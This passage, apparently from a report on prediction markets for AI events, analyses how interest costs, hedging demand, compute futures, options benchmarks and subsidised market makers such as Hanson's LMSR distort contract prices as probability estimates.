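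An increase of 0.72 points is much smaller than Page and Clemen's 4.7 to 10.9 points, and than the 6 points that the extended Antweiler model predicted for the same set-up. Maresca suggests that much of the error in real markets reflects the greater uncertainty of distant events, which the simulation held constant. But uncertainty alone would not make prices systematically too close to 50 cents, because well-calibrated traders who know little about an event can still set prices that match how often such events happen.

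A better explanation may be that nobody in the simulated markets was pushing the price away from the truth. The return traders give up while waiting for a payout only stops them from correcting an error. If an event two years away has a 5% chance, traders who want the safe return of 8% over that time will leave any price between 4.6 and 12 cents alone. All ten simulated traders had good evidence and instructions to maximise their wealth, so they had little reason to move the price from the low end of that range. Real markets have takers who overpay for YES, as Bartlett and O'Hara found on Kalshi.

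The choice of traders also limits what the simulation can show. Maresca left out traders with low risk tolerance because they rarely bought contracts in trial runs, but a long wait would discourage such people most. All ten traders were copies of one model, so they probably disagreed less than people do. The 83% is therefore better evidence that interest brings money into distant markets than of how far interest would correct a real price.

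### Correcting the price of a 2030 contract

Suppose that in December 2026 a YES contract on whether Corvid AI will announce AGI before 2030 costs 20 cents. NO would pay in about three years. Let p be the YES price in dollars and R the amount traders want each $1 to become over that time. If traders all assign the same probability to the announcement, the price can stay at p as long as that probability is between 1 − (1 − p)R and pR. The table shows this range for contracts at 20 and 70 cents. If the exchange pays interest, R includes only the return traders want beyond that interest.

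| Return wanted per year | Interest on the contract | Beliefs that fit 20 cents | Beliefs that fit 70 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | None | 0% to 25% | 62% to 88% |
| 8% | 3.5% | 9% to 23% | 66% to 80% |
| 4% | None | 10% to 22% | 66% to 79% |
| 4% | 3.5% | 19% to 20% | 70% to 71% |

If an exchange pays no interest and traders all want an 8% annual return, a 20-cent price is compatible with every trader thinking the announcement impossible. Gebele and Matthes's average rates of 3% to 7% suggest that the 4% row is more accurate for Polymarket. But about 92% of the prices in their wider sample came from contracts within six months of settlement, and traders may want a higher rate for a three-year wait. The ranges also assume that a dollar is worth the same whether or not AGI arrives.

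For the 20-cent contract, the true belief is probably in the lower part of the range, because a trader who thinks YES is overpriced has to put up 80 cents for three years to bet against it. YES buyers also wait less if they are right, because YES pays soon after the announcement, while NO pays only at the deadline.

The direction of the mispricing is much less clear at 70 cents. The cost of waiting would make YES too cheap, but YES was overpriced at every price level in the single-name markets that Bartlett and O'Hara studied. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for distant AI contracts.

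The return traders want for tying up their money also distorts comparisons between deadlines. If an event is impossible, the market pays no interest and every trader wants 8% a year, YES can still trade at up to 7.4 cents for a deadline one year away, 14.3 for two years, 20.6 for three and 26.5 for four. Reading these prices as probabilities would give a steady 7.4% chance each year. Kalshi's spring 2026 prices for an OpenAI announcement implied about 13% a year. If sellers there wanted 4.5% a year on top of the interest, the true probability could have been as low as 9% a year.

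The same YES prices would also fall over time without any news. A contract on the impossible event could start at 26.5 cents four years before the deadline and fall to 7.4 cents by the last year. On a chart, this would look like traders gradually losing confidence in the event, even though nobody had ever expected it.

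## Hedging demand and contracts on AI policy

The calculations for the 2030 contract assumed that a dollar is worth the same to traders whether or not AGI arrives, but AI events often change how much traders value a dollar. Someone who expects to lose their job if AI improves quickly would value an extra $1,000 more in that future than in one where they still have a salary. They might pay 14 cents for a contract that they think has a 10% chance of paying $1, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. The 4-cent gap between the price and their expected payout is a risk premium.

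### How a premium enters the price

The rule behind a dealer's reservation price also applies to a hedger. A dealer's inventory makes a dollar worth more in one outcome than in the other, and a hedger's salary, business or portfolio of shares does the same. If q is the trader's belief, and u₁ and u₀ are the values of an extra dollar if the event happens and if it does not, the rule in terms of odds is

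p / (1 − p) = q / (1 − q) × u₁ / u₀.

The odds in the price equal the believed odds times the ratio of the two values.

A 10% belief means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. If a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't, the odds implied by the price are 0.167 and the price is 14.3 cents. For someone who gets richer when the event happens, a dollar is worth less in that case, so the price is below the belief. If it is worth 1/1.5 times as much, the price is 6.9 cents. At a belief of 50%, the two ratios give prices of 60 and 40 cents.

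A ratio of 1.5 implies a large loss. A person with logarithmic utility would have to be a third poorer if the event happened than if it didn't, and a more cautious person, with a relative risk aversion of 3, would have to be about 13% poorer.

Traders whose finances don't depend on the event have a ratio of 1, so they would sell YES at any price above 10 cents, and enough of them would remove the premium. A premium lasts if the event makes nearly everyone poorer, or if few people are willing to sell, as is often the case with AI contracts. If the only seller is a dealer with a risk tolerance of $10,000 who also believes the chance is 10%, a hedger could raise the dealer's price to 14.3 cents by buying about 4,050 contracts for $490.

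### Who would buy the insurance

A worker who earns $80,000 and wants a year's pay if AI takes their job would need 80,000 contracts that pay $1 each, which would cost $8,000 at 10 cents apiece. That purchase would equal about a tenth of all trading through early June 2026 in Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027. The contract would also be poor insurance, because it pays if OpenAI announces AGI, and the worker could lose the job without an announcement.

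Many shareholders and staff of AI companies would be richer if their company announced AGI, so they would hedge by buying a contract that pays if it doesn't. Their hedging would lower the price of an AGI contract, while hedging by workers who would lose from AGI would raise it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Investors had good reason to want insurance in July 2026. Armani (2026) reports in *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* that South Korea's main share index fell by a record 33% that month, led by two makers of memory chips for AI. An AI fund that had borrowed heavily lost 67%. The trading firm Jane Street, which had invested in the fund, told employees that it lost $15 billion that month and that its short-dated options had helped little.

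Few investors seem to have used event contracts to hedge. By August, contracts on companies' market values had drawn $230 million in trading on Kalshi and Polymarket, according to Armani. The contracts on Nvidia's data-centre revenue and profit margin and on Broadcom's AI revenue had drawn $124,000, though they bear more directly on whether AI spending is paying off.

Investors can hedge more cheaply with products that follow share prices. In November 2026, Kalshi launched perpetual futures on shares, which are contracts that track a share's price and have no expiry date. Within two weeks, trading in the Nvidia version passed $100 million a day, according to BigGo Finance's *Money Pours Into Kalshi's Perpetual Stock Futures* (2026). Kalshi lets traders in that product take positions worth up to 4.6 times their deposit, so $1,000 of exposure requires a deposit of about $217. Later that month,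 Kalshi added a perpetual future on Anthropic, according to Bulusu's *Kalshi launches Anthropic perps, adds eight more major corporate contracts* (2026).

Kalshi is also developing event contracts meant to persuade large funds and companies to use prediction markets to hedge against losses, according to The Information's *How Kalshi Is Spinning Up New Markets for Big Investors*.

### Kalshi's plan for compute futures

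Compute, the processing time that AI companies rent by the hour on specialised chips called GPUs, is the clearest case for hedging an AI cost. Roberts (2026) reports in *Kalshi's CEO is racing to build a futures market* that the research firm Allium found hourly prices can move by as much as 137% over a year. A futures contract would let a company fix a price in advance, as airlines do with fuel.

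In July 2026, Kalshi announced data tools and event contracts on chip rental prices, which it hopes will become the foundation of such a market. One contract paid $1 if the average rental price of Nvidia's H200 chip in August was above $5 an hour, and YES cost 30 cents on 6 August. Ornn, a firm that tracks rental prices, supplies the figure that settles the contracts. According to Markets Media, Kalshi also combines the prices of its weekly and monthly contracts into a forward curve, an estimate of future rental prices that companies can use as a reference for private deals.

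Hedgers could push this curve in either direction. A startup that rents chips loses when rents rise, so it would buy YES on "above $5". A company that rents out its own chips loses when rents fall, so it would buy NO. If startups set the contract's price and a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to them when rents are high, the 30-cent contract implies a belief of 22%. If the owners set the price and a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to them when rents are low, it implies 39%.

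Neither group of contracts traded much. Through 27 July, GPU contracts with a total face value of $4.4 million had traded on Kalshi, compared with $285,000 on Polymarket, and traders held about 517,000 open GPU contracts on Kalshi. Suppose a startup rents 100 H200 chips around the clock for a month, or 72,000 chip-hours. Each 50-cent rise in the hourly price costs it $36,000. To cover only the first 50 cents, it would need 36,000 YES contracts, about 7% of Kalshi's open GPU contracts.

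The largest buyers of compute may have little need for this insurance. Augment notes that OpenAI has committed to buying capacity years ahead, including $38 billion from Amazon's cloud business over seven years and more than $300 billion from Oracle over five. Companies with such agreements depend less on the hourly price that Kalshi's contracts track.

Prices on GPU rental contracts mostly followed the current rental price. In *Polymarket and Kalshi now predict future GPU rental prices*, Denk and Shehdula (2026) tested for Allium whether traders were anticipating future rates. In six weekly contracts on Nvidia's B200 chip, Kalshi's forecasts two days before settlement were typically 10% away from the final price but within 2.2% of the rental price at the time of the forecast, according to Benzinga's *Kalshi's Nvidia Compute Markets Hit $4.4M* (2026). Six contracts are too few to show whether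 the errors lean in the direction expected from hedging.

Regulators will decide much of what happens next. In August the CFTC asked for public comment on compute futures, including perpetual ones, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). Campbell reports in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME Group, a derivatives exchange, had planned to launch GPU futures on 5 October but did not expect approval in time. In September the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered Kalshi to scrap its AI price tracker, according to Albergotti and Hoffman (2026) in *Trump administration orders Kalshi to scrap AI price tracker*.

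In October, Kalshi was still arguing for separate contracts on the H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units* (Bulusu, 2026). Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, told Roberts that Kalshi has only a "narrow lane" in this market, because large exchanges and banks have the capital to handle big transfers of risk.

### The AI bubble contract

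On 10 October 2026, Polymarket posted that "the AI bubble" had a 6% chance of bursting by the end of the year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) took this to mean a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds through December".

A 6-cent price probably overstates the chance that traders saw. Anyone with a lot of money in AI shares would be poorer after a crash and so has a reason to overpay for YES. If a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to them after a crash as it is otherwise, a price of 6 cents implies that they put the chance at 4.1%. Traders who wanted 8% a year on tied-up money would not have sold YES at 6 cents even if they thought the chance was only 4.4%. With both effects, the chance that traders saw could be as low as 3%.

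The 94% also differs from the chance that AI shares hold their value, because it is only the chance that no burst occurs as the contract defines it. In October, three months after the Korean index had lost a third of its value, traders still treated the burst as a future event. An investor who had bought the contract as protection could therefore lose heavily on AI shares and receive nothing from it.

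### Bitcoin options as a benchmark

To measure a premium, a researcher needs another estimate of the same event's probability. For contracts on Bitcoin's price, the options market provides one. A call option gives its holder the right to buy Bitcoin at a set price, called the strike. Suppose a trader buys a call with a strike of $27,000 and sells one with a strike of $28,000. On the expiry date, the pair pays nothing if Bitcoin is below $27,000 and $1,000 if it is above $28,000. A thousandth of the pair is therefore very similar to a YES contract on Bitcoin finishing above $27,000, so the two should have similar prices.

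Portnaya (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?*, used a formula to make the match more exact. It gives the value of a $1 payment if Bitcoin finishes above the threshold:

value = e^(−rτ) × Φ(d), where d = [ln(S/K) + (r − σ²/2)τ] / (σ√τ).

S is Bitcoin's current price, K the threshold, τ the time left in years and r the interest rate. Φ(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d. The volatility σ is the value at which the Black-Scholes formula, the standard model for pricing options, gives the quoted price of the matching call.

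Portnaya calculated this value every hour from Binance options and compared it with the prices of three Polymarket contracts from August and September 2023. In the main contract, Polymarket's YES price averaged 40.4 cents and the options benchmark averaged 34.8. By the risk-premium formula, that gap would arise if the traders who set Polymarket's price valued a dollar 27% more in the outcome where Bitcoin finished high than options traders did. Across all three contracts, the gap averaged 6.3 points and was largest when the benchmark probability was low and settlement was far away.

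This is weak evidence of hedging. Hedgers also use options, so the benchmark already includes a hedging premium, and the gap measures only what Polymarket's traders paid on top of it. Portnaya attributes the pattern to speculation on unlikely outcomes.

The size of the gap also depends on the benchmark. With options from another exchange, Deribit, the average gap for the same three contracts was 11 points. In a similar comparison for four contracts on the cryptocurrency ether, the gap was 1.3 points. A simulated strategy that bet on the Bitcoin gap closing made an average of 6.7% per trade after costs, but the strategy made only 16 trades, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

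*Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Fabi, Marfè and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, using 255 Polymarket contracts on Bitcoin from 2024 and 2025. Prices on whether Bitcoin would finish above a threshold moved closely with Deribit's options, with an average correlation of 0.97. Correlations were lower, between 0.7 and 0.8, for contracts that paid if Bitcoin touched a price at any time. Adding five points to every Polymarket price would leave these correlations unchanged, so they don't show that the price levels matched.

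Fabi and colleagues' results for contracts on Bitcoin falling to a certain level look more like hedging. Polymarket's price rose further above the benchmark when Bitcoin fell, when volatility was high and when a sentiment index showed more fear. They compare these contracts to expensive crash insurance. But the benchmark for these contracts is an approximation that assumes constant volatility and probably works worst in a crash, so error in the benchmark may explain part of the gap.

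Most contracts on AI milestones have no related option prices to serve as a benchmark. A seller of Bitcoin options can offset the risk by trading Bitcoin, which ties the option's price to Bitcoin's. The release of a model or the signing of a bill has no underlying asset to trade. Contracts on the market values of listed AI companies come closest to having a benchmark, because traders can compare them with options on the same shares.

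### A premium estimated from results

Without a benchmark, researchers can still compare prices with results. Yang (2026), in *Are Prediction Market Prices Probabilities?*, did this for 290,730 settled questions on six platforms, using a formula first developed for catastrophe bonds, which pay investors to take on the risk of disasters such as hurricanes:

price = Φ(Φ⁻¹(probability) + λ).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a normal curve, and λ shifts that point. For a 10% event, Φ⁻¹ gives −1.28. Adding Yang's overall estimate of λ, about 0.18, gives −1.10, which converts back to 13.5%. That is close to the 14.3 cents in the example with a ratio of 1.5.

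To convert a price to a probability, a reader has to subtract λ, which turns a 10-cent price into a 7.2% chance. Yang's summary gives 8.4% for this case, but that would require a λ of only about 0.1.

| Platform | What forecasters have at stake | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Money | 0.187 |
| Polymarket | Money | 0.164 |
| Metaculus | Reputation | 0.287 |
| Good Judgment | Reputation | 0.570 |
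| INFER | Reputation | 0.635 |
| Manifold | Play money | −0.218 |

Yang calls λ a "pricing wedge" and links it to risk premiums. That interpretation is doubtful because a risk premium arises when a dollar is worth more in some outcomes than in others, and the largest values of λ come from platforms where forecasters have no money at stake. Forecasters who overestimate how often things happen would produce a positive λ on any of these platforms.

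The effect of trading volume supports the same conclusion. Yang found that λ was close to zero in markets with more than $10,000 in trading. If an event would make nearly everyone poorer, the premium should remain however much people trade. A gap that disappears as volume rises seems more likely to come from a few optimistic buyers and reluctant sellers.

The formula also fits some Kalshi prices badly. With λ at 0.187, a 50-cent contract should pay out about 43% of the time, but Bürgi and colleagues found that Kalshi's 50-cent contracts paid out about 50%. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Bürgi and colleagues used prices from each market's last ten days, and in Yang's data λ falls from 0.17 when a market opens to almost zero at settlement. Yang's correction is therefore most plausible for AI contracts that are new and have little trading.

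### AI timelines in interest rates

Prices outside prediction markets might also contain a forecast. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to try to infer when investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did.

They start from a standard equation in economics:

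r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures how much people prefer having money now and includes the chance of dying, g is economic growth, and σ measures how much people dislike uneven spending over time. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, or dead. They then lend less or demand higher rates, so expecting either a good or a catastrophic AI outcome should raise r. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%.

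Chow and colleagues then allowed for uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. They assumed that it would kill everyone in 15% of cases and otherwise raise growth to 30% a year.

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
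| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The actual 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and no real rate in their data had ever exceeded 5%. They concluded that investors gave very little weight to transformative AI within ten years.

The method's great advantage over an AGI contract is the amount of money involved. Chow and colleagues estimate that a 3-point rise in long-term rates would take about $1 trillion off the value of US government debt, so anyone who foresaw the rise could make a lot of money.

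Real interest rates are much less precise evidence than a contract. Chow and colleagues' model predicts a real rate of 2.8% even with no chance of transformative AI, 1.2 percentage points above the actual rate. That error is larger than the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, so comparing the two rates can provide evidence against very short timelines but can't distinguish a moderate chance from none. Real rates also rose by about 2 points during 2022, which they attribute mainly to inflation, war and monetary policy. The rates they used are now four years old, so the result describes what investors expected then.

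### When the payout may be worth little

Event contracts on AI can pay out when a dollar is worth less to the holder, a problem that interest rates partly avoid. Suppose a contract pays in five years if transformative AI has arrived, and that the economy grows by 30% a year if it arrives now and by 1.8% a year if it doesn't. People would then be about 3.4 times richer after five years with transformative AI than without it. To someone with logarithmic utility who shares fully in the growth, a dollar would be worth 0.29 times as much with transformative AI as without it.

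If AI also kills everyone in 15% of the cases where it arrives, a dollar is worth nothing in those cases, and the average ratio falls to 0.25. Traders who all believed AI had a 50% chance of arriving would then price the contract at 20 cents. A contract on human extinction would trade at zero whatever traders believed, because no winner could collect.

People who expect such a future can still act on the belief by borrowing. Chow and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of being extinct next year. If the interest rate is zero, that person can borrow $10 now and expect to repay only $5 on average. Enough such borrowers would push up interest rates, even though none of them would want a YES contract. But most people can borrow only modest amounts, and lenders may not notice the risk until it is too late for rates to adjust.

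Payment also depends on courts, banks and exchanges still working after a major upheaval. A trader who doubts they will has less reason to buy YES at a given price.

The discount is much smaller for contracts on a company announcing AGI. A company could announce AGI years before AI transforms the economy, or even if AI never does, and the winners would then spend their dollars in a world much like today's. The price should be closer to the probability traders assign to an announcement, but it is weak evidence about the chance of transformation.

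### A contract on AI chip exports

Laws create clearer winners and losers than most AI milestones do, so contracts on them should attract hedgers if any AI contracts do. Kalshi and Polymarket both offered contracts that paid YES holders if a particular US bill became law in 2026, including one on licences for exporting AI chips.

The price of contracts on AI chip export licensing fell from 42% to 29% in three days, according to Prediction Hunt's *AI Chip Export Licensing Drops to 29%*. In the same week, the Commerce Department withdrew its proposal for a global licensing system because officials disagreed about it. The 29% was an average of 24% on Kalshi and 34% on Polymarket, and nobody could trade at that price on either exchange.

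A chipmaker that expected to lose sales under the law would have reason to buy YES, which would push the price above the probability. Hedging does not easily explain the fall, though, because if beliefs had stayed the same, the ratio u₁/u₀ would have had to drop by 44% in three days. Public news about the Commerce Department's retreat is a simpler explanation.

Officials might have started selling before the news came out, since staff at the department must have known about the disagreement before the public did. But a three-day slide could also be ordinary traders reacting slowly, and the prices alone can't separate the two. Politicians have come under similar suspicion elsewhere. In June 2026, Fortune's *Polymarket* page carried a report that federal investigators were looking into whether George Santos, a former congressman, had illegally bet against his own actions on Kalshi.

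Advance knowledge is probably a bigger problem for contracts on executive orders than for those on bills, because a bill needs public votes in both houses of Congress, while a few aides can draft an order in private. The order to Kalshi about its price tracker is an AI policy decision of this kind.

Le measured a compression of political prices towards 50 cents, which better explains the level of the price. The table applies his estimates for each exchange to the two prices, assuming settlement was more than a month away, and compares the result with a hedging premium.

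| Exchange | Price | Chance if hedgers have a ratio of 1.5 | Chance if prices are compressed as in Le's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 24 cents | 17% | 12% |
| Polymarket | 34 cents | 26% | 28% |

Neither correction closes the gap between the exchanges, and Le's widens it from 10 points to 16. If traders on both exchanges had the same beliefs, a dollar received if the bill passed would have to be worth 63% more, relative to one received if it failed, to the traders who set Polymarket's price than to those who set Kalshi's. Differences in order books or rules are more likely to explain the gap.

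Some contracts depend on a policy that a company sets for itself. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket showed a 40% chance of Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month, according to a post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced. Companies that sell computing time to Anthropic would lose revenue from a pause, so they have a reason to buy YES. With a ratio of 1.5, a price of 40 cents would imply a belief of 31%.

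Anthropic's leaders would also know about a pause before anyone else. If people with that knowledge had traded heavily, the price would probably have been close to zero or $1. A price of 40 cents suggests that they had not, or that the company had not yet decided. Le's figures for politics are a poor guide here, because a market on a company's decision is more like the single-name markets where YES buyers overpaid.

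For bills, compression toward 50 cents is the most likely of the three explanations, because Le found it across hundreds of political events and there is little sign so far of companies using these contracts to hedge. Whether the cause is compression or hedging against the bill matters less when the price is well below 50 cents, since both mean the bill's true chance is lower than its price. Above 50 cents, they imply opposite corrections. A bill at 70 cents could have a chance of about 80% if the price is compressed, or about 61% if the companies it would hurt are buying the contract as insurance.

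## Subsidised market makers and liquidity rewards

Hedgers lose money on average in exchange for protection, and their losses compensate the people who trade with them. A sponsor can accept a loss to get a forecast. Exchanges already pay market makers to post offers, mostly to attract traders. The economist Robin Hanson designed an automated market maker whose losses go to traders who correct its price.

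### Paying for information

Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, describes a case where one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they themselves know nothing. Nobody will bet against that person, so prices never reflect the information. Hanson adds that people who trade only for profit shouldn't want to bet with each other anyway, because one side's gain is the other's loss.

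A sponsor solves both problems by always offering a bet and expecting to lose. Under Hanson's rule, anyone can replace the current probability, r, with a new one, r′. If the event happens, that person receives

b × ln(r′/r),

and if it doesn't, they receive b × ln((1 − r′)/(1 − r)). A negative amount means that they pay. The sponsor picks b, a sum of money, in advance. Each person's reward runs from the previous person's number to their own, so the amounts in between cancel out. The sponsor pays only for the total move from the starting probability to the final one, however many people traded along the way.

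The same rule can run as a market that sells contracts. If traders hold y YES contracts and n NO contracts, a buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises the cost function

C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

and the price of YES is e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)). This is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR.

Suppose a sponsor sets b at $1,000 for the Corvid AI release contract, and the price is 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% buys about 811 YES contracts for $118, which moves the price to 20%. They make $693 if the release happens and lose the $118 if it doesn't. If 20% is right, the average profit is 0.2 × 811 − 118, or about $44. The next contract would cost more than 20 cents, so a trader who doesn't mind risk stops there. This assumes that the trader cares only about the current round, as *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) states explicitly. Someone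 who expects to trade again could gain by initially hiding what they know.

If the price starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, or $693. From any other starting price, the limit depends on the outcome. From 10%, the sponsor can lose up to $2,303 if the event happens but only $105 if it doesn't. A sponsor who believes the probability is 10% therefore expects to pay at most 0.1 × 2,303 + 0.9 × 105, or $325. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that sponsors minimise their expected payment by starting at their own beliefs. If everyone already agrees on 10% but the sponsor starts at 50%, the first trader to correct the price makes $368 on average without giving the sponsor any new information.

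### A dealer whose position is public

If the price starts at p₀ and traders have since bought N more YES contracts than NO contracts, the LMSR price satisfies

log-odds(p) = log-odds(p₀) + N/b.

Chen and Pennock proved that this is the reservation price of a risk-averse dealer with exponential utility, where p₀ is the dealer's belief and b is their risk tolerance. A sponsor who sets b at $10,000 and starts at 12% will quote 18.4% after selling a net 5,000 YES contracts, as the short dealer did in the earlier leaderboard example.

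A subsidised price therefore also depends on the maker's position, but anyone can work out that position if the sponsor publishes b and the starting price. Unlike an ordinary dealer, the LMSR has no spread on very small trades, and the sponsor's program keeps offering to trade whatever happens.

Hanson also interprets the formula as a way of learning from trades, since a purchase suggests the price is too low. In the Glosten-Milgrom example, where 20% of customers knew the answer, each purchase multiplied the odds by 1.5. An LMSR with b set to $1,000 multiplies the odds by 1.5 for every 405 contracts traders buy. The right adjustment depends on how many buyers know something, which the sponsor has to guess when choosing b.

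### How large b should be

If b is too small, a careless trader can move the price a long way, and if it is too large, better-informed traders can't afford to correct the price. In the table, the price starts at 50%, and 20 traders, each with exponential utility and a risk tolerance of $250, all believe the chance is 20%. The third column shows what happens if an uninformed trader spends $50 on YES when the price is 20%.

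| b | Sponsor's maximum loss | Price after the $50 purchase | Price at which the 20 traders stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $69 | 51.5% | 20.4% |
| $1,000 | $693 | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| $10,000 | $6,931 | 20.4% | 38.6% |

In the bottom row, moving the price from 50% to 20% would take $9,163 of NO purchases, and the traders stop well before spending that much. As in other markets of traders with exponential utility, the price settles at an average weighted by risk tolerance, with the starting price counted as one more trader whose risk tolerance is b. A large b makes the price less sensitive to noise, but the sponsor's starting price then always keeps some influence on the forecast.

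*A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) splits the error in a market maker's price into three parts. The first comes from the traders' own mistakes and shrinks as more people trade. The second is the pull of the starting price. The third arises because trading hasn't settled yet. Halving a small b roughly halves the pull of the starting price but doubles the number of trades needed for the price to settle. With b at $100, each of the 20 traders would, on arrival, move the price 71% of the way to their own belief, measured in log-odds. If they disagreed, the price would mostly reflect the latest trader's belief.

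Sponsors rarely know how many traders will come, so several designs let b grow with trading. In a design by the computer scientist Abraham Othman and colleagues, b is a fixed share of the contracts that traders hold. If the share is 5% and traders hold 10,000 YES and 10,000 NO, b is $1,000. As a result, the prices no longer add up to $1. At even odds, YES and NO together cost about $1.07, and a reader has to rescale them to get a probability.

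*Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) points out that b can only rise when it depends on total volume. A burst of trading in the week of an AI launch would leave the price hard to move until the contract ends. The paper proposes mixing several LMSR-style formulas with different depths and adjusting the mix as conditions change.

### Who receives the subsidy

In some AI contracts, a fixed b also sends most of the sponsor's money to the wrong people, those who reveal the answer shortly before the company does. Suppose b is $1,000 and an outside analyst works out months ahead that the chance of the Corvid AI release is 30% rather than 20%. The analyst earns $28 on average by correcting the price. An employee who later learns that the release is certain can make $1,194 by moving the price from 30% to 99%.

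*Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu, 2026) analyses when and at what prices the sponsor's loss builds up, and shows that a sponsor can follow any planned schedule of expected losses by adjusting the market's depth over time. For a release contract, the sponsor could keep the depth parameter b high while outsiders are still researching and cut it before the weeks in which staff know the date. The price would then be less accurate at the very end, when the forecast is least useful for planning.

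### What the exchanges pay for

Automated makers are used less as trading has grown. Polymarket used one until 2022, then moved to an order book. Singh (2025), in *Market Making Mechanisms and Liquidity Dynamics in Blockchain-Based Prediction Markets*, compared the two systems using Polymarket's records. Under the automated maker, users supplied the money, and their losses to better-informed traders offset most of their fee income. Many withdrew before the contract settled. Quoting in the order book was far more profitable, and makers there adjusted their quotes to manage inventory and try to maximise their rewards.

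The table shows what the main venues pay for now.

| Programme | Who pays | What earns the money |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold's automated maker | The question's creator, other users or the site, in play money | Trading against a price that turns out to be wrong |
| Kalshi's Liquidity Provider Program | Kalshi | Meeting quoting requirements agreed in advance |
| Kalshi's Liquidity Incentive Program | Kalshi | Keeping large offers close to the best price |
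| Polymarket's liquidity rewards | Polymarket or any outside sponsor | Keeping large offers close to the midpoint |

Only Manifold's subsidy goes directly to people who correct the price. When a market's creator pays 100 units, Manifold creates 100 YES and 100 NO contracts for traders to trade against. According to Manifold's *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade?*, past trading doesn't itself deepen a YES/NO market, so a single bet can still move the price a lot in a market with high volume.

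The formula also affects the prices at which a subsidy adds the most depth. Raising the price from 50% to 55% costs $106 in a simple pool of $1,000 like the one in the Manifold experiment, and $152 in an LMSR with the same maximum loss. Below 14% and above 86%, moving the price costs more in the simple pool. Chen and Pennock proved that if two market makers have the same maximum loss, neither can be deeper than the other at every price, so a sponsor has to decide where depth matters most. For an AGI contract, that is probably below 20%.

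Some Manifold users exploited subsidies by adding money to a question, betting on it and then withdrawing the money. According to Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?*, users can no longer withdraw a subsidy, and the site adds new subsidies slowly and at random times.

Kalshi pays certain firms to quote prices in certain markets. In its *Liquidity Provider Program*, firms with a market maker agreement bid in an auction by stating the lowest payment they would accept to meet the quoting requirements. In June 2026 the programme covered nine groups of markets, none of them about AI. They included New York's hourly weather, oil prices and musicians' streaming numbers.

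Most US members can earn money from the other scheme, Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program*, which runs until 1 January 2027 and offers between $1 and $1,000 a day per market. Kalshi checks the order book at a random moment in every second. Offers score more the larger they are and the closer they are to a reference price. If the discount factor is 0.5, an offer two cents behind that price counts for a quarter as much as one of the same size at that price. Kalshi ignores any second in which either side of the order book is too thin, and reduces the payout in proportion to the seconds ignored.

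Polymarket checks once a minute. According to Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards*, the score for each contract offered is

((v − s)/v)²,

where s is the offer's distance from the midpoint and v is the greatest distance that counts. If v is 3 cents, an offer 1 cent away scores four times as much as one 2 cents away. Makers who quote only one side get a third of the score when the midpoint is between 10 and 90 cents, and nothing outside that range. Anyone who wants rewards on a 5-cent AGI contract therefore has to offer to buy as well as sell.

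Outsiders can add to the reward pool. TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?* gives the example of a sponsor who deposits $1,000 with a daily limit of $100, so the money lasts ten days. The sponsor gets no money back. TradeInformer thinks the most obvious sponsor is someone with a large position in a thinly traded market, who wants a good price rather than an accurate one.

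*CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission warned exchanges about faults in their filings for incentive programmes and signalled closer scrutiny.

### Whether rewards buy information

The clearest field result comes from a contract on which no news was likely. On 17 February 2026, someone added about $70,000 in rewards to Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027. Telonex's *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market*, an analysis by a data vendor, compares the week before with the three days after:

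| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts at the best bid and ask | | 23.5 times as many |
| Cost of pushing the price up by 1 cent | | 7.8 times as much |
| Cost of pushing the price down by 1 cent | | 12.7 times as much |
| Active makers in a day | 302 | 639 |
| Share of volume from the top five makers | 56.5% | 36.9% |

The spread was already about a tenth of a cent, so it could not narrow further. YES still cost 3 or 4 cents. The rewards made the price harder to distort, but someone who thought YES was a cent too expensive would also have had to spend 12.7 times as much to correct the price.

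This case covers only one market, with no comparison group and no news that could have tested whether the price became more accurate. AI release contracts differ because makers can lose money to traders who already know the answer. Suppose a maker earns $10 a day, a tenth of a $100 daily reward, for offering to buy 1,000 contracts just below 40 cents and sell 1,000 just above it. If an employee who knows about the launch buys all 1,000 at 41 cents, the maker loses $590 when the contracts pay out $1 each, which is equal to 59 days of rewards.

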